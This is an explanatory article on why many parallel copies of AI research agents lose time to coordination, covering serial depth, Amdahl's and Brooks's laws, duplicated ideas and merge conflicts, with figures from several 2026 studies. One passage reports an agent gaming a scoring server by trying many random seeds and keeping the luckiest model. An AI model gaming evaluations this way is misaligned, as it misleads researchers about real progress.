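# Coordination overhead among many parallel copies of AI research agents

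## Parallel research agents and the claim that more copies mean faster research

An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It writes code, runs an experiment, reads the result and picks the next step, repeating this until it reaches an answer or exhausts its budget. Training a model produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a developer can start as many agents from that file as the available processors can hold. These agents are copies that differ only in their instructions, tools and context (the text each is currently processing).

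Forecasts of rapid AI progress often rest on the number of copies of an AI agent that developers will be able to run. Unlike a lone agent, a group of copies has to divide the task, keep up with one another's results and combine the pieces. Coordination overhead is the time, quality and tokens that the group loses to this extra work. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and its cost is usually measured in them.

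### How copies run side by side

In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. Each agent trained models in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that it wouldn't disturb the others. The agents posted findings to a common forum, uploaded snapshots of their code to a common store, and submitted predictions to a remote server that returned a score. The researchers kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident. They prescribed no workflow, so each agent chose its own hypotheses and experiments.

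The nine agents therefore had the same weights and access to the same forum, code and logs, but separate contexts. If one agent spends six hours on a dead end, the other eight have no information about it until that agent posts a note and they read it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) identifies this separation as one of the properties that make a team of agents resemble a network of computers, in which every machine has its own memory and none has a view of the whole.

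When the agents build one program together, each usually edits a separate working copy of the code repository and merges its changes later. UT Austin's course slides *Parallel subagents* describe the usual procedure. A coordinator, which may be an agent or a script, launches only tasks whose inputs already exist, and all other tasks wait until the finished pieces have been tested together.

### The claim and its numbers

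Wen and colleagues write that running thousands of their agents in parallel could, in principle, "compress months of human research into hours". In their own, far smaller experiment, nine agents worked for a total of 800 agent-hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and outscored the methods that two of the researchers had spent a week tuning by hand. The larger claim depends on agent-hours being interchangeable, in which case 800 agents could have done the same work in one hour for the same money.

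Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems do AI research at expert level, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's processors could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. To show why the number of researchers matters, the paper argues that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many. Its signatories include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

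Losing nine in ten researchers may well slow a laboratory down, but that is weak support for the claim that adding researchers would speed it up. The laboratory would lose work it badly wanted done, whereas to use a million more researchers it would have to find a million further things worth doing at the same time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated effort and the difficulty of parallelising valuable research contribute to diminishing returns. They separately mention long training runs as slowing research, and they do not settle how large the resulting speed-up would be.

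Others close to the technology expect a smaller speedup. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, later said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well; the company had not run the comparison because running thousands of agents is so expensive. Brown does not expect AI research to speed up 100-fold any time soon, though he did not rule out a threefold speedup.

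The writer Ramez Naam is even more sceptical about what large groups can achieve, but his doubts are mainly about solving harder problems rather than about speed. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he concedes that more agents solve many problems faster, but argues that they add much less to the ability to solve harder ones. "Months into hours" is a claim about speed, so the relevant disagreement is over how much faster each additional agent makes the work.

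### Why a second research team differs from a second factory

Doubling a factory's workers, machines, land and materials can at least double its output, since the new half can do exactly what the old half does. Doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, attributes the difference to the nonrivalry of ideas. One person's use of a rival good, such as a car, leaves less for others, whereas any number of people can use a nonrival idea, such as an algorithm, at once. A second car is therefore worth about as much as the first, while a second paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing. It may usefully confirm that the first was correct, but a tenth confirmation adds very little.

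Nonrivalry also helps a group of agents, because every copy can use one agent's discovery without having to rediscover it, provided the discovery reaches them. So the value of an additional agent depends on whether it does something no other agent is doing and whether the others can use what it finds. Copies of one model are more likely to duplicate each other's work, because the same weights given similar instructions tend to produce similar ideas. Trammell suggests that physics might have reached quantum mechanics sooner with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins, who would all have shared the same biases.

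### Speed-up and serial depth

Speed-up is the time one agent needs to reach a result divided by the time a group needs to reach the same result, or S(n) = T(1)/T(n), where T(n) is the elapsed time with n agents. If ten agents finish in a quarter of the time one agent needs, the speed-up is 4, and the group uses 2.5 times as many agent-hours. If the group finishes sooner but its result is worse, this ratio overstates the speed-up.

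Some of the shortfall would arise even without any coordination overhead, because some steps can't start until others finish. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a software interface comes first. Documentation, a parser and benchmarks can then proceed in parallel, integration tests need all of these, and release comes last. If each of the six tasks takes an hour, one agent needs six hours and three agents need four, because the chain from interface through parser and tests to release is four tasks long. The speed-up is 1.5, and it would be the same with a hundred agents.

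Research has many chains of this kind. An experiment's result often determines which experiment is worth running next, and a training run is itself a long sequence of computations that depend on earlier ones. In the weak-to-strong project, a fine-tuning run took Wen and colleagues up to two hours. Ten such runs in succession, at two hours each, would take twenty hours however many agents the developer assigned. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Research on small models could therefore conceivably take "hours", but answering a question that requires a full-scale training run could not.

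### Amdahl's law

The standard formula for this limit comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967) was arguing against building computers out of many processors. On the machines of his day, housekeeping (moving and managing data) took about 40 percent of the instructions executed, and this work seemed to be sequential by nature. Even if designers halved it, he reasoned, the remainder would hold the whole machine to between five and seven times the speed of sequential processing. His paper contains no equations. In the form now customary, Amdahl's law is

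S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

where s is the share of the work that is serial, measured as a fraction of the time one worker needs for the whole job, and n is the number of workers. The serial share takes as long as ever; the rest shrinks in proportion to n. As n grows, S approaches 1/s and never passes it.

If 5 percent of the work in a research project is serial, 1,000 agents give a speed-up of 1/(0.05 + 0.95/1,000), or 19.6. The first 100 agents already give 16.8, so the other 900 add less than 3.

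| Agents | Speed-up, 1% serial | Speed-up, 5% serial | Speed-up, 50% serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 |

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested whether Amdahl's law holds for language models. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty programming subtasks and assigned the subtasks in advance, which left the agents little to coordinate. Eighteen subtasks were independent in the most parallel sets, while sixteen depended on one another in the most serial sets. The speed-ups followed the order the law predicts, with almost no gain on the serial sets. On the parallel sets the mean speed-up was 2.19, significantly below Amdahl's bound. Teams running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the gap, and teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant shortfall. The teams were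 far smaller than a thousand agents, but the law does seem to set a ceiling on speed-up for agents as it does for processors.

A well-known objection to Amdahl's law is that it assumes a fixed problem size. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported that three physical simulations at Sandia National Laboratories ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors, although 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the work was serial. Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of only about 110 to 200 for those serial shares. The reported speed-ups were larger because scientists with a bigger machine run a bigger simulation, and nearly all the added work is parallel.

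Research laboratories would surely do the same and use more agents to test more ideas, which would keep the agents busy. But Gustafson's simulations produced finer detail in the same time, whereas "months into hours" means reaching a given result sooner, so the fixed-size formula is the right one for that claim. Testing more ideas shortens the wait only if the additional ideas differ from those already under test and one of them makes some of the remaining steps unnecessary.

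Amdahl's formula also leaves out coordination overhead. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds it by replacing n with n × E, where E is an efficiency between 0 and 1. With 5 percent serial work, ten agents and E = 0.5, the speed-up falls from 6.9 to 4.2. If E stays constant, the penalty almost vanishes in large groups. A thousand agents at half efficiency are equivalent to five hundred at full efficiency, but the speed-up falls only from 19.6 to 19.3. With a constant E, one more agent also always helps at least slightly. Adding agents can slow a project down only if E falls faster than n rises, and software engineers have long reported that something like this happens in groups of people.

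### Brooks's law and what copies might escape

Brooks (1975) wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a claim now known as Brooks's law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification. He objected to the man-month as a unit of work. A project's cost varies with the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress does not, because people and months are interchangeable only when workers can split a task and do it without communicating, as in reaping wheat. Measuring research in agent-hours can lead to the same mistake of treating workers and time as interchangeable.

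Brooks gives the example of a job estimated at twelve man-months, which three people are scheduled to finish in four months. The first quarter of the job takes two months instead of one, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which uses three man-months that weren't in the estimate. The work also has to be divided again among five people, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. At the end of the third month, the five people have one month left to do more than seven man-months of work, so the product is as late as it would have been if nobody had been added.

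Training is the source of overhead that copies of a model could most plausibly avoid. Brooks says it grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Trammell points out that a new copy can start with the same weights and context as an agent already at work, and can read code and experiment logs without years of education. He expects this to bring a large one-time improvement when machines take over from human researchers. But a copy that starts with another agent's entire context also starts with that agent's view of what to try next, so the developer saves on training but risks duplicated work.

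If each of n workers must coordinate with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 communication paths, whether the workers are people or AI agents. That is 3 paths for three workers, 45 for ten, and 499,500 for a thousand. Agents can exchange messages faster than people and can post to a forum instead of writing to each colleague. But if a thousand agents post one note each and each agent reads every other agent's note, that makes 999,000 readings, and each one uses up context the agent needs for its own task. Agents that read selectively use less context but will sometimes miss an important note.

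Tasks whose steps must be done in order still cannot be divided among copies. Brooks's example was debugging, where one fault often hides the next. An agent may well finish each step faster than a person would, but this helps a single agent as much as a group, so it does not increase the speed-up from adding copies. It is less clear how much redividing the work would slow a group of agents. A developer can start every copy on the first day and so avoid adding workers to a late project, but research plans change as results arrive, and a large group may have to redivide its work many times.

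### Where the losses arise

Besides serial depth, a group of research agents can lose time and quality in several ways. Copies may choose the same experiment and duplicate each other's work. Agents that edit the same program may produce merge conflicts, where two changes touch the same lines and version control cannot combine them. They may also produce semantic conflicts, where the changes combine without a warning but the program then breaks or contradicts itself. A result that one agent needs may sit unread in another agent's context or notes. If one agent posts a mistaken result, all the others may build on it. Messages, summaries and reviews take up a growing share of each agent's budget as the group expands. Agents may also have to queue for experiment compute, the processors that run the experiments rather than the agents. Good coordination can ease this shortage but cannot remove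 it.

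## Duplicated effort when copies choose the same work

Two agents duplicate work when one attempts what the other has already done or is doing, and the second attempt adds nothing. This happens because agents often can't see what the others are about to try, and because copies of one model tend to prefer the same option. Each cause makes the other worse. If every agent could see the others' choices, a shared preference would do little harm, since the second agent would see that the favourite was taken and choose something else. If agents can't see each other's choices, they will sometimes pick the same work even without a common preference, and much more often when they all favour one idea.

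### The expected number of distinct ideas

Suppose n agents each pick one idea without seeing the others' picks, and each picks idea i with probability p_i. One agent passes over idea i with probability 1 − p_i, so all n agents pass over it with probability (1 − p_i)^n. The chance that at least one agent tries it is 1 minus that. Adding up these chances over all the ideas gives the expected number of distinct ideas that the group tries:

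D(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

If a coordinator assigns six ideas to six agents, one each, the group tries all six. If each agent instead chooses without knowing the others' choices and is equally likely to pick any idea, each idea has a 66.5 percent chance of being tried, and the group tries about 4.0 ideas on average. If the agents share a preference, so that each has a 50 percent chance of picking the same favourite and a 10 percent chance of picking each of the other five, the average falls to about 3.3. Someone will almost certainly try the favourite, but each of the others has only a 47 percent chance of being tried.

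The table extends the calculation to larger groups. In the first two columns of results, there are as many ideas as agents. In the last column, there are infinitely many ideas, but all the agents rank them in the same order, and each chooses the k-th favourite with probability proportional to 1/k².

| Agents | All ideas equally attractive | Half the choices go to one idea | Steep common ranking |
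|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 63 | 40 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 394 | 43 |

In the first two cases, the group wastes roughly the same share of its effort as it grows, so ten times as many agents still try about ten times as many ideas. With the steep ranking, going from 100 agents to 1,000 only slightly more than triples the number of ideas tried. The loss at 1,000 agents therefore depends mostly on how steeply the copies' shared ranking favors the top ideas, and on whether the supply of worthwhile ideas grows with the group.

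*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) applies similar reasoning in reverse. It estimates how many unique ideas a language model could produce in all, based on how many it has generated and how many of those are unique. An idea counts as unique if its similarity to every earlier idea is below 0.8, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The estimate holds only for the prompting technique used. A different prompt may draw on a different pool of ideas, which is one reason to give copies different instructions.

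The formula covers only a single round of choices, whereas agents that share results can avoid finished work in the next round. It also treats all ideas as equally valuable. Agents may well favour an idea because it is the most promising, and in that case little is lost if they miss the least popular one.

### How alike the copies' choices are

Several experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggest how often copies make the same choices. In an early version of one, 30 agents running the same model started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their git branch (a separate line of changes to the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents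 each to create something impressive, over half chose to build either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can compile its own source code. Although these agents could message one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

A branch name is a trivial choice, and eighteen agents that share one may be writing different code. The ray tracers and compilers are closer to the research case because the agents chose the same things to work on. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more because their contexts will differ, but copies inside one developer's research programme would probably share much more context.

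In machine-learning research, the preference that copies share is partly for changes to the optimiser and learning rate (the settings that control how a model updates during training). In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose edits to training code or prompts over 500 iterations, and kept each edit that improved a score. On all four of their language tasks, the text of the edits stayed varied, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 percent. They attribute this partly to the model's prior, which strongly favours optimiser and learning-rate changes, and partly to the rule for accepting edits, which amplified the skew. The study followed one agent over time, not many agents choosing at once, but copies would all draw on the same prior. A developer who looked for duplicates by comparing lines of code would miss most of them.

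Copies of better models may still choose the same work. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, their outputs score higher on correctness but often become more similar.

Human researchers also duplicate each other's work, so forecasts need to compare copies with people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested ways of generating product ideas and found that people working without AI produced the most diverse set. People who chose the problem and left the solution to an AI agent came second. Instructing an agent to make existing ideas bolder greatly reduced diversity, contrary to what the experimenters expected. Generating product ideas differs from doing research, where the evidence is less one-sided. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews earlier work predicting that researchers who rely on one model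 will make correlated analytical choices, but its subtitle describes coding agents as "methodologically diverse".

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, observed the shared preference in a long engineering task, rewriting libexpat (a library that reads XML files) in assembly language. In their system, an advisor agent normally assigns each worker agent its next experiment. For comparison, they withheld the advisor's proposals from the workers. In one round of the first run, the advisor proposed three different features, but the three workers, which saw neither the proposals nor each other's code, all built the same one. None of their versions improved the score. Later in that run, two workers submitted files that were identical except for one label. In each of the other two runs, all three workers also chose a feature in common.

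Without assignments, the workers made 84 percent less progress on this task from one saved starting point and 53 percent less from another. On a second task, speeding up a small program for a simulated processor, the shortfalls were 11 and 46 percent. Each figure is an average of three runs. Zhang and colleagues caution that their examples do not show how often duplication occurs or how much of the shortfall it explains. The advisor's proposals may also have been better than the workers' own ideas.

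### Nine agents with and without different starting points

The weak-to-strong experiment included a test of whether different starting points keep copies apart. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the fraction of the distance between the weak teacher and a properly supervised student that the method closes:

PGR = (student trained with the method − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

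A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it matches a student trained on correct labels. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the main task was to judge pairs of chat responses. The best of the four methods the researchers tuned by hand reached a PGR of 0.23, and the nine agents reached 0.97.

Those nine agents were the directed arm of the experiment. Each began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. The nine agents in the undirected arm started without suggestions, soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score.

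To track the narrowing, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, distillation and data filtering. At each step they computed the Shannon entropy of the families that the active agents were working in:

H = −Σ q_j log₂ q_j

where q_j is the share of agents in family j. If all nine agents work in one family, the entropy is 0 bits. If they work in nine different families, it is log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits. With five agents on self-training and the other four in families of their own, it is 1.9 bits. In the undirected arm the entropy collapsed quickly as agents crowded into a few directions, self-training above all. The assigned directions prevented the collapse.

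The undirected agents presumably had the forum and the shared code too, since Wen and colleagues describe no difference between the arms except the starting directions. Reading each other's findings did not stop these agents from choosing similar work. It may even have encouraged them to, because an agent that reads of another's success has good reason to try a variation on it. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* supports this explanation by tracing the loss of diversity mainly to how agents are connected and influence one another. Planning further ahead did not help either. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas, the pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this.

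The comparison used one team of nine agents in each arm. The confidence bands around the entropy come from resampling the agents within a team, so they don't measure how differently a second team would have behaved. The scores also need some caution because agents could submit predictions to the scoring server without limit. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.

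Results outside the original task were mixed. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the stronger ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the half-point gain was within the noise. They suspect that the way they elicited the model's preferences was at fault, and they tested only one idea. The experiment shows that distinct directions helped nine agents score higher on one benchmark, but it is still unknown whether they would also help agents find results that hold at production scale.

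### Claims that arrive too late

An agent can duplicate work even when the others announce what they are doing. Zhang and colleagues traced an example in CORAL, an existing framework whose agents choose their own experiments and share their attempts and notes. Two of the four agents working on the libexpat task, A and B, started from the same version of the code and both decided to make the parser reject a certain kind of duplicate attribute. A submitted first and raised the best score from 8.42 to 8.74 on a scale of 100. Two minutes later, B submitted nearly identical code and got the same score. B had looked at the shared log only at the start of its session, before A submitted.

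Both agents noticed the overlap. A recorded it in the shared notes, and B filed its result as an independent confirmation. Both then chose the same next feature, and B posted a note claiming it so that the other agents would not build it. But A had last listed the notes before B posted the claim, so A built the feature as well. Both versions scored 9.79. Within 13 minutes, both agents had built the same two features, and the second version of each feature did not raise the best score. CORAL still marked both of B's attempts as improvements, because it compares an attempt with the version it started from, not with the best so far.

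This is a single episode from a run with 290 attempts, so it can't establish a rate of duplication, but it does show how duplication happens. An agent that checks the notes once per experiment doesn't see new claims until the experiment ends. That delay was a matter of minutes in the CORAL run, but it could be much longer in the weak-to-strong project, where fine-tuning runs took more time.

*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) measured the effect of better information in a simulation with 32 agents. The agents were scripts that picked tasks from a fixed pool, so model preferences and code quality had no effect. In the first condition, the scripts picked freely. In the second, a script had to lock a task before starting it, so two scripts couldn't do it at the same time. In the third, the scripts also checked a shared record and skipped any task that another had finished.

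| Condition | Share of completed work that repeated a finished task | Distinct tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 3.84 |
| Locks and shared record | 0% | 8.00 |

Locks alone did not prevent most of the duplication. A script releases its lock when it finishes, and without a record of completed tasks, another script can then repeat the task.

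Language-model agents would probably waste less than the scripts did in the first condition, because an agent that opens a repository will often see that a feature already exists. They would probably waste more in the third condition, because the scripts checked the record every time, whereas agent A in the CORAL run did not reread the notes. Research ideas also partly overlap, which Sarkar acknowledges the measure misses. The zero is best read as what full compliance can achieve on tasks with clear boundaries. Sarkar built the coordination tool being tested and leaves trials with real agents to future work.

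### What duplication does to results

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared agents that share everything to agents that share nothing. The full system is a team of nine agents that keep a common record of experiments, criticise each other's proposals and regroup when progress stalls. On one task, the agents had to improve the training code of a small language model, with five minutes of training per experiment. The score was validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The original code scored 0.998.

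In the comparison run, six agents each worked alone. Within their first two experiments, five of them found the same first improvement, which was to halve the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates). Duplicates used roughly a third of the group's budget of 50 experiments. The best of the six agents finished at 0.9833, while the full system reached 0.9777.

Chance probably doesn't explain that gap. The standard deviation between random seeds was about 0.0007, and three runs of the full system finished between 0.9777 and 0.9795, though the independent agents had only one run. Duplication could explain at most part of the gap. The full system also had three analyst agents, which planned experiments for the others. Another arm kept the common record and the mutual criticism but fixed the teams in advance. It also finished at 0.9833, so sharing information was not enough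 to get the better score. The independent agents also had a problem that was nearly the opposite of duplication, because those that made progress after the common first step ended up with incompatible versions of the code. With no shared files, the group could not combine their gains.

A single agent running the same total of 50 experiments reached 0.9790, better than the best of the six. It could build each experiment on all its earlier ones, whereas each of the six had only about eight experiments to build on. With enough processors, the six agents would finish their 50 experiments far sooner but would not yet have matched the single agent's result, so counting experiments per hour would overstate their speed-up.

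In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison, but their agents shared a record of earlier trials. The agents again trained a small language model to reach a low number of bits per byte, this time under limits on file size and training time. The starting score was 1.0810, and each group had 200 trials.

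| Group | Score after 200 trials (lower is better) | Trials per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One generalist agent | 1.0754 | 2.26 |
| Ten agents with identical prompts | 1.0745 | 16.79 |
| Ten specialists | 1.0731 | 18.15 |

Ning and colleagues also grouped the proposals into clusters of similar ideas and converted the entropy of the clusters into an effective number of ideas. This number was 41.1 for the ten identically prompted agents and 61.9 for the single agent. The ten copies thus explored less widely than the single agent, presumably because it learns the outcome of each trial before choosing the next, while the ten choose several trials at a time based on much the same record.

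Yet the ten copies scored slightly better and finished their trials in about 12 hours, where the single agent needed nearly 90. Each group ran only once, so the differences in score may be chance. If so, ten identical agents reached an equivalent result about seven times as fast as one. With a shared record, the copies did about as well as a single agent after the same number of trials, unlike the six isolated agents in AutoScientists. In a further run without the record, the score after 200 trials was 1.0774, worse than any group in the table. Duplication narrowed the search in this case but took away only a modest part of the gain from working in parallel, at least with ten agents and trials of about ten minutes.

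### When a second attempt is worth paying for

Some repetition is good practice. The score of a training run varies with the random seed, so a change can look like an improvement by luck. In AutoScientists, every agent builds on the best version so far, so one lucky result would distort all later comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore had the system repeat a promising run with a second seed whenever the improvement was at most twice the standard deviation between seeds. It then accepted the change only if both runs beat the current best.

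By that standard, much of the accidental duplication went to experiments that least needed repeating. In the full system's run, halving the batch size improved the score by 0.0090. That is about nine times the standard deviation, even using the higher of the paper's two estimates (0.001), so a single run was enough to establish the improvement. Three later changes in the same run improved the score by only 0.0004 to 0.0006 each, so they did need repeating. Agents that choose freely tend to repeat obvious ideas, and a second test is least necessary when an obvious idea has a large effect. The CORAL duplicates were even less useful as confirmation, because the two agents wrote nearly the same code and ran it against the same tests.

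Repetition is easier to justify when attempts often fail. If one attempt at a difficult proof or program succeeds with probability q, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 0.2, six attempts raise the chance of success from 20 to 74 percent. That figure assumes that the attempts fail independently, but copies of one model often don't. Anthropic, for example, saw agents with similar projects hit similar failures. Replication has the same limit. A second copy can readily show that a result depended on a lucky random seed, but it is much less likely to catch an error in the first copy's reasoning, because it may well make the same one.

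## Conflicting edits to shared code

Agents working on different tasks can still interfere with each other, because different tasks often require changes to the same program. If one agent adds a new optimiser to a training script while another rewrites how the script loads its data, someone still has to combine their changes into a single working script.

### From a working copy to the shared version

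Software teams usually use git to combine their work. Git is a version-control program that stores every saved state (commit) of a project. Everyone builds on a shared branch, usually named "main". An agent starts from a working copy of main, edits it and commits the changes. It then pulls any changes other agents have since added to main, merges them with its own, runs the tests and pushes the result to main. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, the agent often opens a pull request instead, which asks a maintainer to accept the merge.

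To merge two versions, git compares both with their most recent common ancestor. If only one version changed a passage, git keeps the change. If both changed the same lines in different ways, git has no rule for choosing between them, so it reports a merge conflict and stops. It also reports a conflict if one agent deleted a file that another edited, or if two agents created files with the same name but different contents.

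*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes git worktrees, the usual way to give each agent its own working copy of the code. Each worktree has its own directory and branch, but all of them share one store of the project's history, so creating one takes almost no time or disk space. Agents working in a single directory could overwrite each other's files without warning. With worktrees, no agent sees another's unfinished edits, and git can detect overlapping changes when the branches are merged.

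When each agent edits its own copy of the code, conflicts don't surface until integration. An agent works from the version it last pulled while other agents keep changing the main branch, so it may spend an hour building on code that no longer exists there. Merging more often shortens the time an agent works from an outdated version, but each merge requires another round of tests and fills some of the agent's context with other agents' changes.

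### Conflicts that git does not detect

A semantic conflict occurs when two changes that are each correct on their own can be merged cleanly but break the program together. Suppose one agent renames the function `load_data` to `load_dataset` and updates every call to it. Meanwhile, another agent, whose copy predates the change, writes a new file that calls `load_data`. The agents edited different files, so git merges their work without a warning. The program then fails when it reaches the new call because `load_data` no longer exists. Both agents' tests may have passed before the merge.

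*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) recorded a similar failure between two real agents. One renamed `edit_file` to `edit_files` and made it handle several files at once. The other kept working with the version it could see, which took a single filename. After the merge, a list of files reached code that expected one name, and the command failed because it treated the whole list as a filename.

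Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, distinguish between conflicts that stop a program from compiling and conflicts that let it run but behave wrongly. The second kind is probably more dangerous in research. If one agent changes a training loss from a sum over examples to an average, while another tunes the learning rate for the sum, the merged script may run without errors but train badly. A third agent could then conclude that one of the two ideas does not work.

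### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a large project that used this cycle of copying and merging. He had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three processor families, and it passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

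The project had no coordinator, and the agents could not message each other. Each agent worked in its own container with its own clone of the repository. To claim a task, it added a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git's synchronisation forced the later one to choose another. When an agent finished, it pulled, merged the others' changes, pushed its own and deleted its text file. A new session then started in a fresh container. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent but that the agents could handle them. He does not say how many there were or how much time they took.

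The work was easy to divide as long as many tests failed for unrelated reasons, because each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the test suite, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program to compile, such as SQLite, Redis or Lua.

The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it was one large task rather than hundreds of small ones, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen agents were no more useful than one. This resembles Brooks's example of debugging, in which one bug hides the next. Separate working copies did not help because the agents had no different bugs to work on.

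Carlini divided the task again using GCC, an established C compiler. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. Agents could now fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

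The method relied on a correct compiler that already existed and could stand in for any part of the new one. A research group can sometimes do something similar by putting one new component at a time into a training pipeline that already works. But it may have no such reference when building something for the first time.

Near the end of the project, new features and bug fixes frequently broke existing functions. Carlini added automatic tests to keep such changes out, but still could not remove several of the compiler's limitations. Some of the breakage may have come from semantic conflicts between agents, although a single agent extending a 100,000-line program would probably break things too. The project shows that 16 agents can build a large program together, but Carlini did not run a single agent for comparison, so the speed-up is unknown.

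### Conflict rates on GitHub

The best counts of merge conflicts between agents come from public repositories. Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 2,807 repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI's Codex opened about two-thirds of the pull requests. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which uses the same dataset, every repository had at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

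Parallel work was common, with 79.4 percent of the pull requests open at the same time as another agent's in the same repository. To find out how often such changes collide, Xu and colleagues chose one overlapping pair from each of 747 repositories and merged the two versions with git. They could test 716 pairs:

| Pair of pull requests | Pairs tested | Merge conflicts | 95% confidence interval |
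|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the same agent product | 601 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| From different agent products | 115 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

The first row is closer to the case of many copies, although two pull requests from one product may come from different versions of its model. If each pair among ten simultaneous changes had a 19.8 percent chance of conflicting, about nine of the 45 pairs would conflict. Repositories that use several products may differ in other ways, such as how many people direct agents at the same code, so the higher rate for different products does not necessarily mean that copies coordinate better.

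About 84 percent of the conflicting files contained source code, rather than settings or lists of dependencies. In 58 percent of the reported conflicts, both agents had changed the same part of a file. In 27 percent, one had deleted a file that the other had changed, and in 15 percent, each had created its own version of the same new file. At least some of this last group probably came from duplicated work.

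Xu and colleagues call their rates a conservative lower bound because the replay could detect only textual conflicts. The rates are a lower bound on the share of pull request pairs that are incompatible in some way, but they may overstate the work that conflicts cause. A maintainer may have intended to accept only one of the two pull requests, so nobody had to resolve the conflict.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared each pull request with the main branch instead of with another pull request. Of 107,026 pull requests from the same five agents, 27.67 percent conflicted. The sample contained only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging, so the rate for all pull requests could be quite different. The conflict rate rose with the size of the change, from about 10 percent in the group with a median of 2 changed lines to nearly 30 percent in the group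 with a median of 25, then levelled off at about a third. Small changes conflict less often partly because they touch fewer lines, and perhaps also because agents finish them sooner, before the main branch has changed much.

People have merge conflicts too. Ghiotto and colleagues, whom Ogenrwot and Businge cite, found that nearly 20 percent of merges in 2,731 Java projects needed manual work. That is almost the same as the rate for pairs from the same agent. But the developers actually carried out their merges, while the agent merges were hypothetical, so we can't tell from these numbers whether agents conflict more often than people.

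### Two agents with one feature each

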